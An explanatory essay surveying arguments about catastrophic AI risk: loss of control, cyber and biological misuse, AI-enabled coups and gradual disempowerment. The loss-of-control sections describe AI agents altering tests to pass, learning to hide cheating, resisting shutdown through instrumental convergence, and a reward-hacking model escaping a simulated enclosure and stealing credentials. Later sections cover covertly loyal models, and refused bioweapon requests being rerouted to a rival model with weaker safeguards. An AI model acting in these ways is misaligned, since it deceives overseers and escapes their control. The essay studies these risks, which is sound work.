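Christiano's argument about capabilities relies on the recent pace of progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of his examples, a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. A year ago AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and now they do about 40%. He also thinks AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and he expects something similar in AI research itself. If AI systems can do that research, each improvement makes them better at it, so the next improvement comes sooner. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that Christiano thinks six months of fully automated research could yield more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design behind today's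 language models.

Christiano puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, but he has little confidence in the data. He concedes in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and needs scarce computing power. The argument doesn't require this speed, however. Stuart Russell says in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case "isn't about imminence", and it would still hold if such systems arrived in 2050. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an AI system could be dangerous once it surpasses people in enough areas, even if not in all of them.

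The claim about training is that reinforcement learning can reward cheating that developers fail to catch. A system tries many ways of doing a task, a grader scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. The score only approximates what the developers want. If a programming agent can pass a test by altering it, and the grader doesn't notice, training makes the agent more likely to alter tests. Developers can penalise only the cheating they catch, so the system may learn to hide its cheating better rather than stop. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) describes how Christiano expects this to escalate, with the system coming to treat the rules, and the people who impose them, as obstacles.

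Experiments offer some support. In one described in Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Anthropic researchers trained a model in a setting where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. When they later tested its hacking ability, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. The test was artificial, but it suggests that a habit of exploiting rewards can spread to other behaviour.

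### Why a harmless goal could lead to conflict

Instrumental convergence is the reason to expect an AI system with the wrong goal to come into conflict with people rather than merely be useless. It is the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Money, information and good health would help someone cure a disease, win an election or sail round the world. Similarly, an AI system can rarely achieve its goal, whatever it is, after people switch it off, so a system that plans well has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to acquire computing power and to stop people from giving it a different goal.

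An AI system would not need malice or a fear of death to harm people. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retold in the Los Angeles Times, an AI system whose only instruction is to make as many paper clips as possible eventually turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories, harming people because they are in the way.

The reasoning about paper clips also applies to a less remote example, systems that pursue high scores. If a task is hard enough, the surest way to get a high score is to take over the grading. The company would undo this if it found out, so the system has a reason to hide what it did or to gain control over the company's computers. Mowshowitz thinks this could grow into an attempt to take over the world, if only to protect the original fraud.

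That last step is far from certain. A system whose goal is one high score today gains little from holding power next year. Mowshowitz himself lists milder outcomes, in which the system might stop because it already had its reward or because going further seemed too risky, or people might catch it while they could still stop it. Instrumental convergence is most convincing for goals with no natural stopping point, such as "as many as possible" or "for as long as possible". Nobody knows how often training produces such goals.

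### Detection and recovery

People could still prevent a disaster if they noticed the fault and fixed it. Developers now use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and they read the reasoning that models write out before acting. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Christiano thinks nobody has yet shown that these methods work. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says that even the human-feedback method he helped invent "will probably break down at some point". He expects AI development to become so hard to follow that people will need AI systems to check other AI systems, which may themselves hide what they are doing.

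Whether people could recover depends on how much the AI systems still need them. A system that runs in a data centre relies on human workers for electricity and repairs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, described to the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez how that reliance could end. Countries would convert car factories to make robots, as they once did for war production, and superintelligent systems would direct the robots' movements. Governments would have strong reasons to allow this, because the first to build such an economy would gain an enormous military and economic advantage. People might therefore give up the means of recovery before any conflict began.

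### Why its holders rank this threat first

Most disasters leave survivors who can rebuild and learn from what went wrong, but Hinton says that with AI, "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance". Yoshua Bengio argues that even a low probability of such a large loss matters. He calls even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" unacceptable (Wiblin, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*).

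A misaligned AI system could also carry out the other threats. In his second lecture, Christiano mentioned cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns, new kinds of weapon and the seizure of robots. A human group that released a deadly pathogen would have to fear catching it, and most groups want something that requires other people to be alive. An AI system would have neither reason for restraint. This is a good argument that an AI system could do more damage with weapons than a terrorist could.

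However, it also makes the threats harder to rank. If a rogue system killed people with an engineered virus, the deaths would count towards both loss of control and biological weapons. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons worse but sees no credible way for it to cause extinction in the near term. He and Christiano could agree about the weapons and still disagree about whether an AI system would ever choose to use them.

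### Disagreements among people who fear loss of control

People who share this fear disagree about how soon it could happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI that surpasses every human expert. AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Individual views have also shifted quickly. In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). He now thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year. In late 2025, most of the safety experts who spoke to Obsolete had recently pushed their dates back slightly.

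Experts' estimates of the probability of doom haven't all moved in the same direction. David Dalrymple, who previously worked on mathematical proofs that AI systems are safe, has lowered his to 5%. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he now has some hope that well-aligned AI systems will recognise shared ideas of what is good and join forces against dangerous systems.

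They also disagree about whether present methods might be enough. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the plans to fail. Bengio wants to replace present methods with "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, though Wiblin (2026) says critics worry it could arrive too late to matter. In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, Hinton says he hopes to create AI systems that will always like people more than they like themselves. Christiano's research centre is working on a fallback in case today's methods fail completely, and he puts the fallback's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

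These differences affect what each person recommends. Someone who agrees with Irving might want to slow down until the evidence improves, while Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should build superintelligence.

### Does a chain of uncertain steps make disaster unlikely?

Some critics dismiss the whole argument. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, calls loss of control a "made-up risk" from science fiction and compares it to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. Objections to particular steps in the argument are more useful because they show what evidence could settle the dispute.

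One objection is that the argument needs all five claims to be true. Suppose each has an 80% chance. The probability that all five hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or 33%. An argument made entirely of likely steps can have an unlikely conclusion. The result is also sensitive to small changes: 63% for each step gives about 10%, and 87% gives about 50%. Hubinger and Soares could therefore be much closer on each step than their final numbers suggest.

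This calculation is valid only if each 80% is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. People who estimate each step separately often ignore the connections between them. For instance, very fast progress would both make AI systems more capable and leave less time to find their faults.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of fast progress, which makes each step 95% likely, and a 50% chance of slow progress, which makes each step 65% likely. Each step still has an average probability of 80%, but the chance of all five happening is 77% in the fast case and 12% in the slow one, which averages to about 44%. Correlations can also lower this combined chance. For example, if an early failure frightened governments into acting, later failures would become less likely.

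The five steps are not the only route to loss of control. Overreliance on AI could lead to passive loss of control without any misaligned system. If such routes had a 10% chance of leading to loss of control whenever the five-step route failed, the total probability would rise from 33% to about 39%.

The same arithmetic applies to the optimistic case. For people to stay in control, developers may have to notice the fault, find a fix, persuade their rivals to adopt it, prevent the theft of dangerous models and repeat all this for every new generation of AI. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is also 33%. Multiplying probabilities helps find the step on which two people disagree, but the final number depends heavily on how they divide up the argument.

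### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun argues that people seek power because they evolved as a social species, and that developers have no need to build that drive into machines. Instrumental convergence answers the simplest version of this objection, since a system could seek power as a means to another goal without wanting it for its own sake. But LeCun can reply that developers choose the goals, and that a system with modest goals and firm limits would have little use for power.

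That reply assumes that developers can reliably give a system the goals they choose, but the claim about training is that they can't. Current systems' behaviour doesn't settle the question. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that today's AI systems mostly seem nice. Good behaviour is some evidence of good goals, but a system whose only goal was high scores would also behave well while people could still penalise it.

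In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, the podcaster Liron Shapira and the AI developer Craig Kaplan debate whether a contented "stoner" AI could survive competition with a "Caesar" AI that wants to conquer everything. If it could not, one ambitious system might be enough to cause a disaster, even if most were harmless. Kaplan would rely on a large network of AI systems that check one another. This could work if the systems stay independent, but the agents involved in the break-ins of summer 2026 cooperated with each other.

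### Can people correct faults as they appear?

Societies usually make technologies safer by learning from accidents, and the economist Noah Smith expects the same with AI. In Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith argues that incidents of rogue AI lower the chance of doom because society responds to them, although his overall estimate of that chance has risen tenfold. Hinton hopes for something similar. According to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), he told an interviewer that a "Chernobyl" could come this year or next, such as a worldwide power cut or a week-long collapse of the payment system. He thinks the world would recover and its leaders would finally come to their senses. Despite his estimates, he does not call himself a doomer.

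Learning from accidents requires a disaster bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive, and enough time afterwards to act. Christiano doubts there will be much time, since he sees a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He also worries that correcting visible faults may teach systems to hide them, in which case a fall in incidents could mean either that AI had become safer or that it had become better at hiding its faults.

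Developers would find it hard to pause even after a clear warning. Christiano thinks security at the leading AI companies is too weak to keep thieves from taking a very powerful model during a long pause. Mowshowitz points out that if one were stolen, the developer would be in a close race with someone even less able to handle the model safely.

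## The case for weapons and cyberattacks

An AI takeover requires a system that pursues the wrong goal and hides it. People who want to cause mass harm with AI need only a capable tool and defenders who respond too slowly. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* argues that such a disaster, such as a catastrophic hack or a new pathogen, is more likely than one caused by rogue AI.

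The core of the argument is that the danger depends on how many people can do great damage as well as how many want to. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) points out that only a few actors control nuclear weapons, whereas AI spreads quickly among states, companies and everyone else. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people would kill a million strangers if they could, and one in 10,000 of them has the skill, so there is one capable attacker. If AI raises that share to one in 100, there are 100 capable attackers, though nobody has become more malicious.

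Attackers with smaller aims are common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believes states were behind about 75% of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Insider.gr's *Anthropic* summarises a September report by the AI company Anthropic on misuse of its model Claude. In one case, weapons builders in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. When a test apparently failed, they returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

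### Breaking into a hardened network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. It had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In earlier simulations AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy had none. Each model had to gain administrator control of a fictional company's research systems, and AISI gave it no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, give these results:

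| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Progress has been fast. AISI reported that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to solve an easier AISI network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but three months later it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the tasks models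 can complete become almost six times longer in a year, rather than almost three times.

Zero Energy lacked many of the obstacles that might stop a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching for intruders, and some Windows protections were off. A setup error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

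Tests on real software and hardware also show limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

The missing safeguards matter less because attackers are not limited to the companies' own services. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and remove its safeguards. AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. One test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Haigh expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027, but AISI cautioned earlier this year that the measured lag does not show whether open models will repeat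 the latest jumps in ability.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

So far, attackers have mostly used AI for simpler work. On 24 November the NCSC reported that attacks using autonomous tools built to test an organisation's defences had risen markedly since September. Some attackers broke into systems and others knocked services offline. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says they exploited weaknesses that organisations had left in place for years, rather than new vulnerabilities, and that AI can now find these weaknesses in minutes. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the attacks were cheap and persistent, and attackers ran the tools on inexpensive open models or bought access from illegal resellers.

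Familiar methods can still do a lot of damage because many systems are vulnerable to them. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attacker who used two companies' AI products against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised some 400 million records. The attacker set the tasks and left the AI to work out the steps. However, there are known remedies for familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC says that basic precautions now matter even more.

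### From cybercrime to catastrophe

Cybercrime matters to both halves of the dispute because it is an agreed near-term harm and a possible route to catastrophe. It already costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Computers control electricity switching, dams and refrigeration. Britain and EU governments blame Russia's security service for a cyberattack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people in winter. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI attacks on British critical infrastructure by 2028. A criminal gang and a hostile state can exploit the same weakness with the same tool, so the harm depends largely on which system they attack.

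The record of past cyberattacks is a reason to doubt that future ones will be catastrophic. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI noted in October 2025 that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack ever, did $10 billion of damage. Other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions. Reaching the Delphi study's financial threshold for catastrophe would take ten times the damage NotPetya did.

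Halstead also doubted that AI could do so much varied work alone in unfamiliar systems. The Zero Energy results weaken that argument considerably. They weaken his first argument less, although it relies on a record from a period when a major attack needed scarce experts. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist, warned that nobody has comparable data for a technology this new, so people may feel safer than they are.

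Attackers' motives have probably limited the damage too. The NCSC says Russia deliberately keeps its cyber campaigns below the threshold of armed conflict, and a ransomware gang needs victims who can still pay. AI could give similar abilities to people with less reason to hold back. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over" the internet within months, possibly causing billions of dollars in damage. Some experts consider this far-fetched, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Even if Amodei is right, an attack on that scale could kill many people without threatening humanity's survival.

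### Will defenders catch up?

Sayash Kapoor expects attackers to have the advantage for only a few years. According to Mediafax, he thinks automated tools can speed up the search for vulnerabilities immediately, while defences take time to adapt. Defenders can search with the same tools, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is fixed. In November, governments and companies rushed out updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on.

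AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how defenders can use AI to harden systems and detect threats. The British government plans to do this nationally, although the NCSC warns that AI could shift the balance towards attackers, as Futurescot reports. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, said in 2025 that both sides were still experimenting and that the net effect was unclear.

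Attackers could have a lasting advantage even without better tools than defenders, because they need only one way in, while an organisation has to close all of them. The NCSC now tells organisations to install security updates within hours, not days. But ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* notes that energy companies run old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet, and such equipment can be difficult to update. Security staff call October 2026 "Black October" because AI exposed vulnerabilities faster than many of them could respond.

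Defenders also have to strengthen their systems again when new models appear. If they get access to a powerful closed model first, they may have four to seven months before an open one matches it. A well-run bank could fix many of its weaknesses in that time, but a water company with decades-old controls might not. Kapoor could be right about most organisations but wrong about some of those whose failure would hurt the most people. A temporary advantage is also little comfort if a single attack during that period could do irreversible damage. Such damage is easier to imagine from a pathogen than from a computer virus, because a vaccine cannot reach millions of people in a day the way a software fix can reach millions of machines.

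### Biological weapons

Steph Guerra, the RAND biologist on WIRED's panel, worries that tools for planning experiments could reduce the time and expertise that dangerous work requires. David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, told The New York Times that a chatbot had explained to him in detail how to make a pathogen more dangerous and use it in an attack. According to The Straits Times, the chatbot later gained safeguards.

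Anthropic's September report describes attempts to use Claude for dangerous biology. Researchers with a state grant wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to make it spread more easily or evade the immune system. The work was for a military research institute. Claude refused the most sensitive requests, so the researchers' platform sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards. One company's refusals therefore give limited protection. Such requests are also hard to judge, because this kind of research can help to develop vaccines.

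Sceptics reply that instructions alone do not give an attacker a weapon. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that an attacker would still need specialised expertise and the ability to do the laboratory work. These obstacles are greatest for a lone beginner. A state weapons programme already has the staff and equipment, so AI would help it less with the basics. AI may make the most difference to people who have some training and access to a laboratory but lack particular skills. The researchers in Anthropic's report were closer to that group than to beginners.

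Safeguards on specialised biological models are also uncertain. In October 2026 AISI assessed open-weight protein models, whose developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Doing so reduced dangerous abilities with little harm to useful ones, but further training by a user might restore what the developers had left out. AISI studied what models can do and Anthropic studied what people ask of them, but neither measured how much a model helps an inexperienced person with the laboratory work, the step that sceptics doubt most.

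### Military and nuclear use

RAND's researchers also concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reports that they thought this could change if governments made AI part of the decision chain or if an AI system gained unauthorised access.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will never take the first of these steps because leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over such a decision. This, it says, is why Joe Biden and Xi Jinping so easily agreed not to let AI make it. This is a good argument against the fear of an automated launch, but it is less reassuring about AI that supplies the information a leader acts on. Georgia Cole of the think tank Chatham House describes such a case in Digi24's *Cine câștigă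 în domeniul IA, câștigă totul*, in which AI mistakenly detects signs of a nuclear attack and a leader authorises retaliation.

A less extreme version of this nearly happened in spring 2026. Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, recounts a CNN investigation into a US analyst who asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. An official noticed the mistake only when armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air.

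Heidy Khlaaf has a similar worry about nuclear systems. She considers current models extremely unreliable and expects that using them to operate these systems could cause catastrophic failures. Such failures would not strictly be misuse, since nobody would intend the harm, and they could happen without a misaligned system. Khlaaf also objects that people often discuss extinction without quantified evidence, whereas engineers can test a specific system for specific faults.

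Simulations are harder to interpret. Digi24 reports that researchers at King's College London found AI models choosing options that involved nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises. Signalling can mean a threat or a raised alert, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models launched weapons. Governments also wouldn't have to give a model the role it had in the simulation. AI might make some nuclear accidents less likely. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list new vulnerabilities and new pathways to nuclear use as risks of commercial technology, but they list greater confidence in warning systems as a benefit. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable, described in FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), also considered how AI could both reduce and add to nuclear risks.

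### Is misuse a larger threat than loss of control?

Misuse requires fewer new developments than an AI takeover, but it would probably leave more survivors. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a team that looked for ways AI could kill everyone. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not cause extinction. The team considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but very difficult to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world.

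Vermeer's team studied an AI attacker, but the same physical limits apply to human attackers. It found that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to get people's help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. Human attackers would already have the goal, but the last requirement would be especially hard for them because they would have to complete the attack while society collapsed around them.

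Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI system already in control would not need one decisive weapon, because it could use simple methods and take as long as it liked. If so, loss of control has the worse possible outcome, and misuse can have the greater expected harm only if it is much more likely. Suppose misuse would kill 100 million people and loss of control all 8 billion. Misuse would then have to be more than 80 times as likely to have the greater expected death toll. On these assumptions, someone who gives loss of control a 10% chance could not rank misuse first, but someone who gives it 0.1% could if they put misuse above 8%. Misuse can rank first much more easily if the threats are ranked by how likely they are to kill a million people in the next few years.

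Misuse and loss of control also overlap. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities in their list. An attacker who leaves more of the work to AI has less control over what it does. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals, a fear prompted by the break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026. If a criminal gave those instructions, the attack would be both misuse and a loss of control.

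Progress on one threat may do little about the other. A model that always obeyed its user would not seize power for itself, but it would carry out a terrorist's orders. If developers learned to make AI obedient before they learned to keep it from dangerous people, misuse could become the larger threat. Better protection against the theft of powerful models would reduce both threats.

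## The case for concentrated power and gradual loss of human influence

A president or a company chief could use obedient AI to stay in power permanently. Today, anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group might no longer need their consent. People could also lose their influence without any plot, as companies and governments gradually stop needing them. Neither outcome requires a rogue AI system or a weapon of mass destruction.

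### Coups with fewer accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. In Forethought's summary of the work, they name leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy and give three reasons why AI would make one easier.

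AI could help a few people seize power in at least three ways. First, it could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd can't be sure that they will, but he could be much surer of drones that obey only him. Second, an executive might train a model to serve him covertly, and if it passed the usual tests, the army might buy it without knowing that it was loyal to him. Third, a few people in a company or government could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to gain power step by step, until they were able to stage a coup.

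Like a terrorist, someone plotting a coup wants AI that obeys him, so solving alignment would not stop him. But a coup could also lead to a loss of control, because a plotter who has replaced his human subordinates with AI has nobody left to restrain the AI if it turns out to have goals of its own.

Governments would probably have to hand a lot of military and administrative work to AI before people's refusal to cooperate stopped mattering, and they may be slow to do so. But a regime that got that far might be very hard to remove, because dictatorships often end when generals switch sides or when police stand aside during mass protests. A bloodless coup would rank very low by expected deaths, yet it could be an existential catastrophe if it permanently ended political freedom everywhere. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues gave power centralization more than a 10% chance of causing a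 catastrophe by 2030, even with practical mitigations.

Yoshua Bengio worries about more than coups. He told Transformer that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and that politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power against their opponents. Much of this could be legal. He also fears loss of control. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he describes autonomous action by AI agents as the central threat, and also worries about their ability to form bonds with individuals and persuade them to act against the common interest.

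### Zuckerberg's argument and Meta's interest

In an interview relayed by JawaPos' *Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that centralisation worries him more than any specific risk that other people raise. In his essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that because people disagree about what makes a good life, no single AI system, and no small group of experts in charge of one, could decide well for everybody. He would instead spread superintelligence widely, and he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". According to Sunnetci's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (2026), Zuckerberg accepts that AI could help attackers, strengthen government surveillance or escape human control. He hopes to prevent a single dominant superintelligence by maintaining several competing AI systems and keeping most computing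 power directed at people's goals.

Meta would gain from this policy. It has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Fortune (2026) notes, and free, downloadable models make it harder for the leaders to charge for theirs. Its commitment to openness has also varied. *Mark Zuckerberg slams centralisation of AI power, challenges OpenAI-Anthropic approach*, in The Indian Express, reports that Meta moved away from open models in 2025, when it fell behind. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, report that it then prioritized proprietary models that it could charge for, though it released a small open-weight model on the day the essay came out.

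His rivals have interests too. Financial Express reports that some venture capitalists suspect market leaders who call for a slowdown of wanting to protect their lead. Bengio, who runs a nonprofit, also worries about concentrated power but doesn't share Meta's reasons for doing so, so the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that access to AI gives people power. Meta promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for additional computing power, in which whoever has the most money can buy the most. A citizen with one free agent would hardly be a counterweight to a company running a million of them. Platformer makes a different criticism, that Zuckerberg redefines safety as a question of who holds power rather than whether people can control the systems. Giving everyone an agent does not restore control if the agents disobey their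 owners.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks an existential catastrophe could also grow out of harms that are not existential on their own. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the usual picture as "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. In her "accumulative" alternative, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

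Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot. Governments absorbed in crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same blackout after a terrible month.

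The story is a thought experiment with invented numbers, not a forecast. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is good evidence that a crisis can become global, but not that survivors could never rebuild, so her argument supports a global catastrophe better than an existential one. She allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis that concerns only catastrophic risk.

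### Why institutions serve people

Gradual disempowerment does not require a blackout or a collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, boycotting and striking. The institutions' dependence on human work and thought also gives people a less visible influence, which Kulveit and colleagues consider more important.

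In the economy, businesses and workers depend on each other. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops stock what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and businesses would cater to whoever received it.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to each other's material could keep such an ideology going without many human believers.

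People could lose influence to AI without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fear a neighbour that replaces its own with AI. Each decision to replace people makes sense to those who make it. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

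### From lost wages to lost political influence

The argument is easiest to check by following one chain of effects, from jobs to politics. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. AI could eventually do the complex tasks too. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that wages will stay high.

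As wages fall, governments collect less tax from workers and come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers. A year-long strike by half of them would cost the treasury about $40 billion. If AI companies later provide $90 billion of the total and workers only $10 billion, the same strike would cost about $5 billion, and AI could keep most services running during it.

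A government in that position has less reason to educate its citizens or give in to their demands. It may also have less to fear from them, because police and soldiers come from the population and sometimes refuse to act against it, while automated forces might not refuse. Elections could continue while ministers rely on AI to advise them and to draft and interpret laws.

Some historical evidence supports this argument. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. People there tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Many other states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan went from autocracy to democracy about two generations after they began to invest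 in their people.

But Norway has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order matters. Established democracies might stay democratic if they decided how to share AI's wealth while workers still had leverage. But even Norway has always needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so no oil state is a full test of what happens when a government hardly needs its people.

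### Present harms as early stages

These accounts blur the line between present harms and catastrophe in the wider dispute. Kasirzadeh quotes a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team. He did not consider her concerns "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, the kinds of harm Gebru studies could be the start of a catastrophe.

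Disinformation would make it harder for voters to agree on a response to job losses. Inequality would give the owners of AI more money to lobby against that response, and dependence on AI would make its adoption hard to reverse. Ranking these harms by the damage they do today would miss their contribution to the later loss of control over institutions. Comparing a small present harm with a large future one would then partly mean comparing two stages of the same process.

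Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social harm has existential implications. A voice-cloning scam can ruin a family without weakening a country's institutions. Showing that a particular harm is an early stage requires explaining how it weakens people's ability to correct later harms.

### Would money, votes and ownership protect people?

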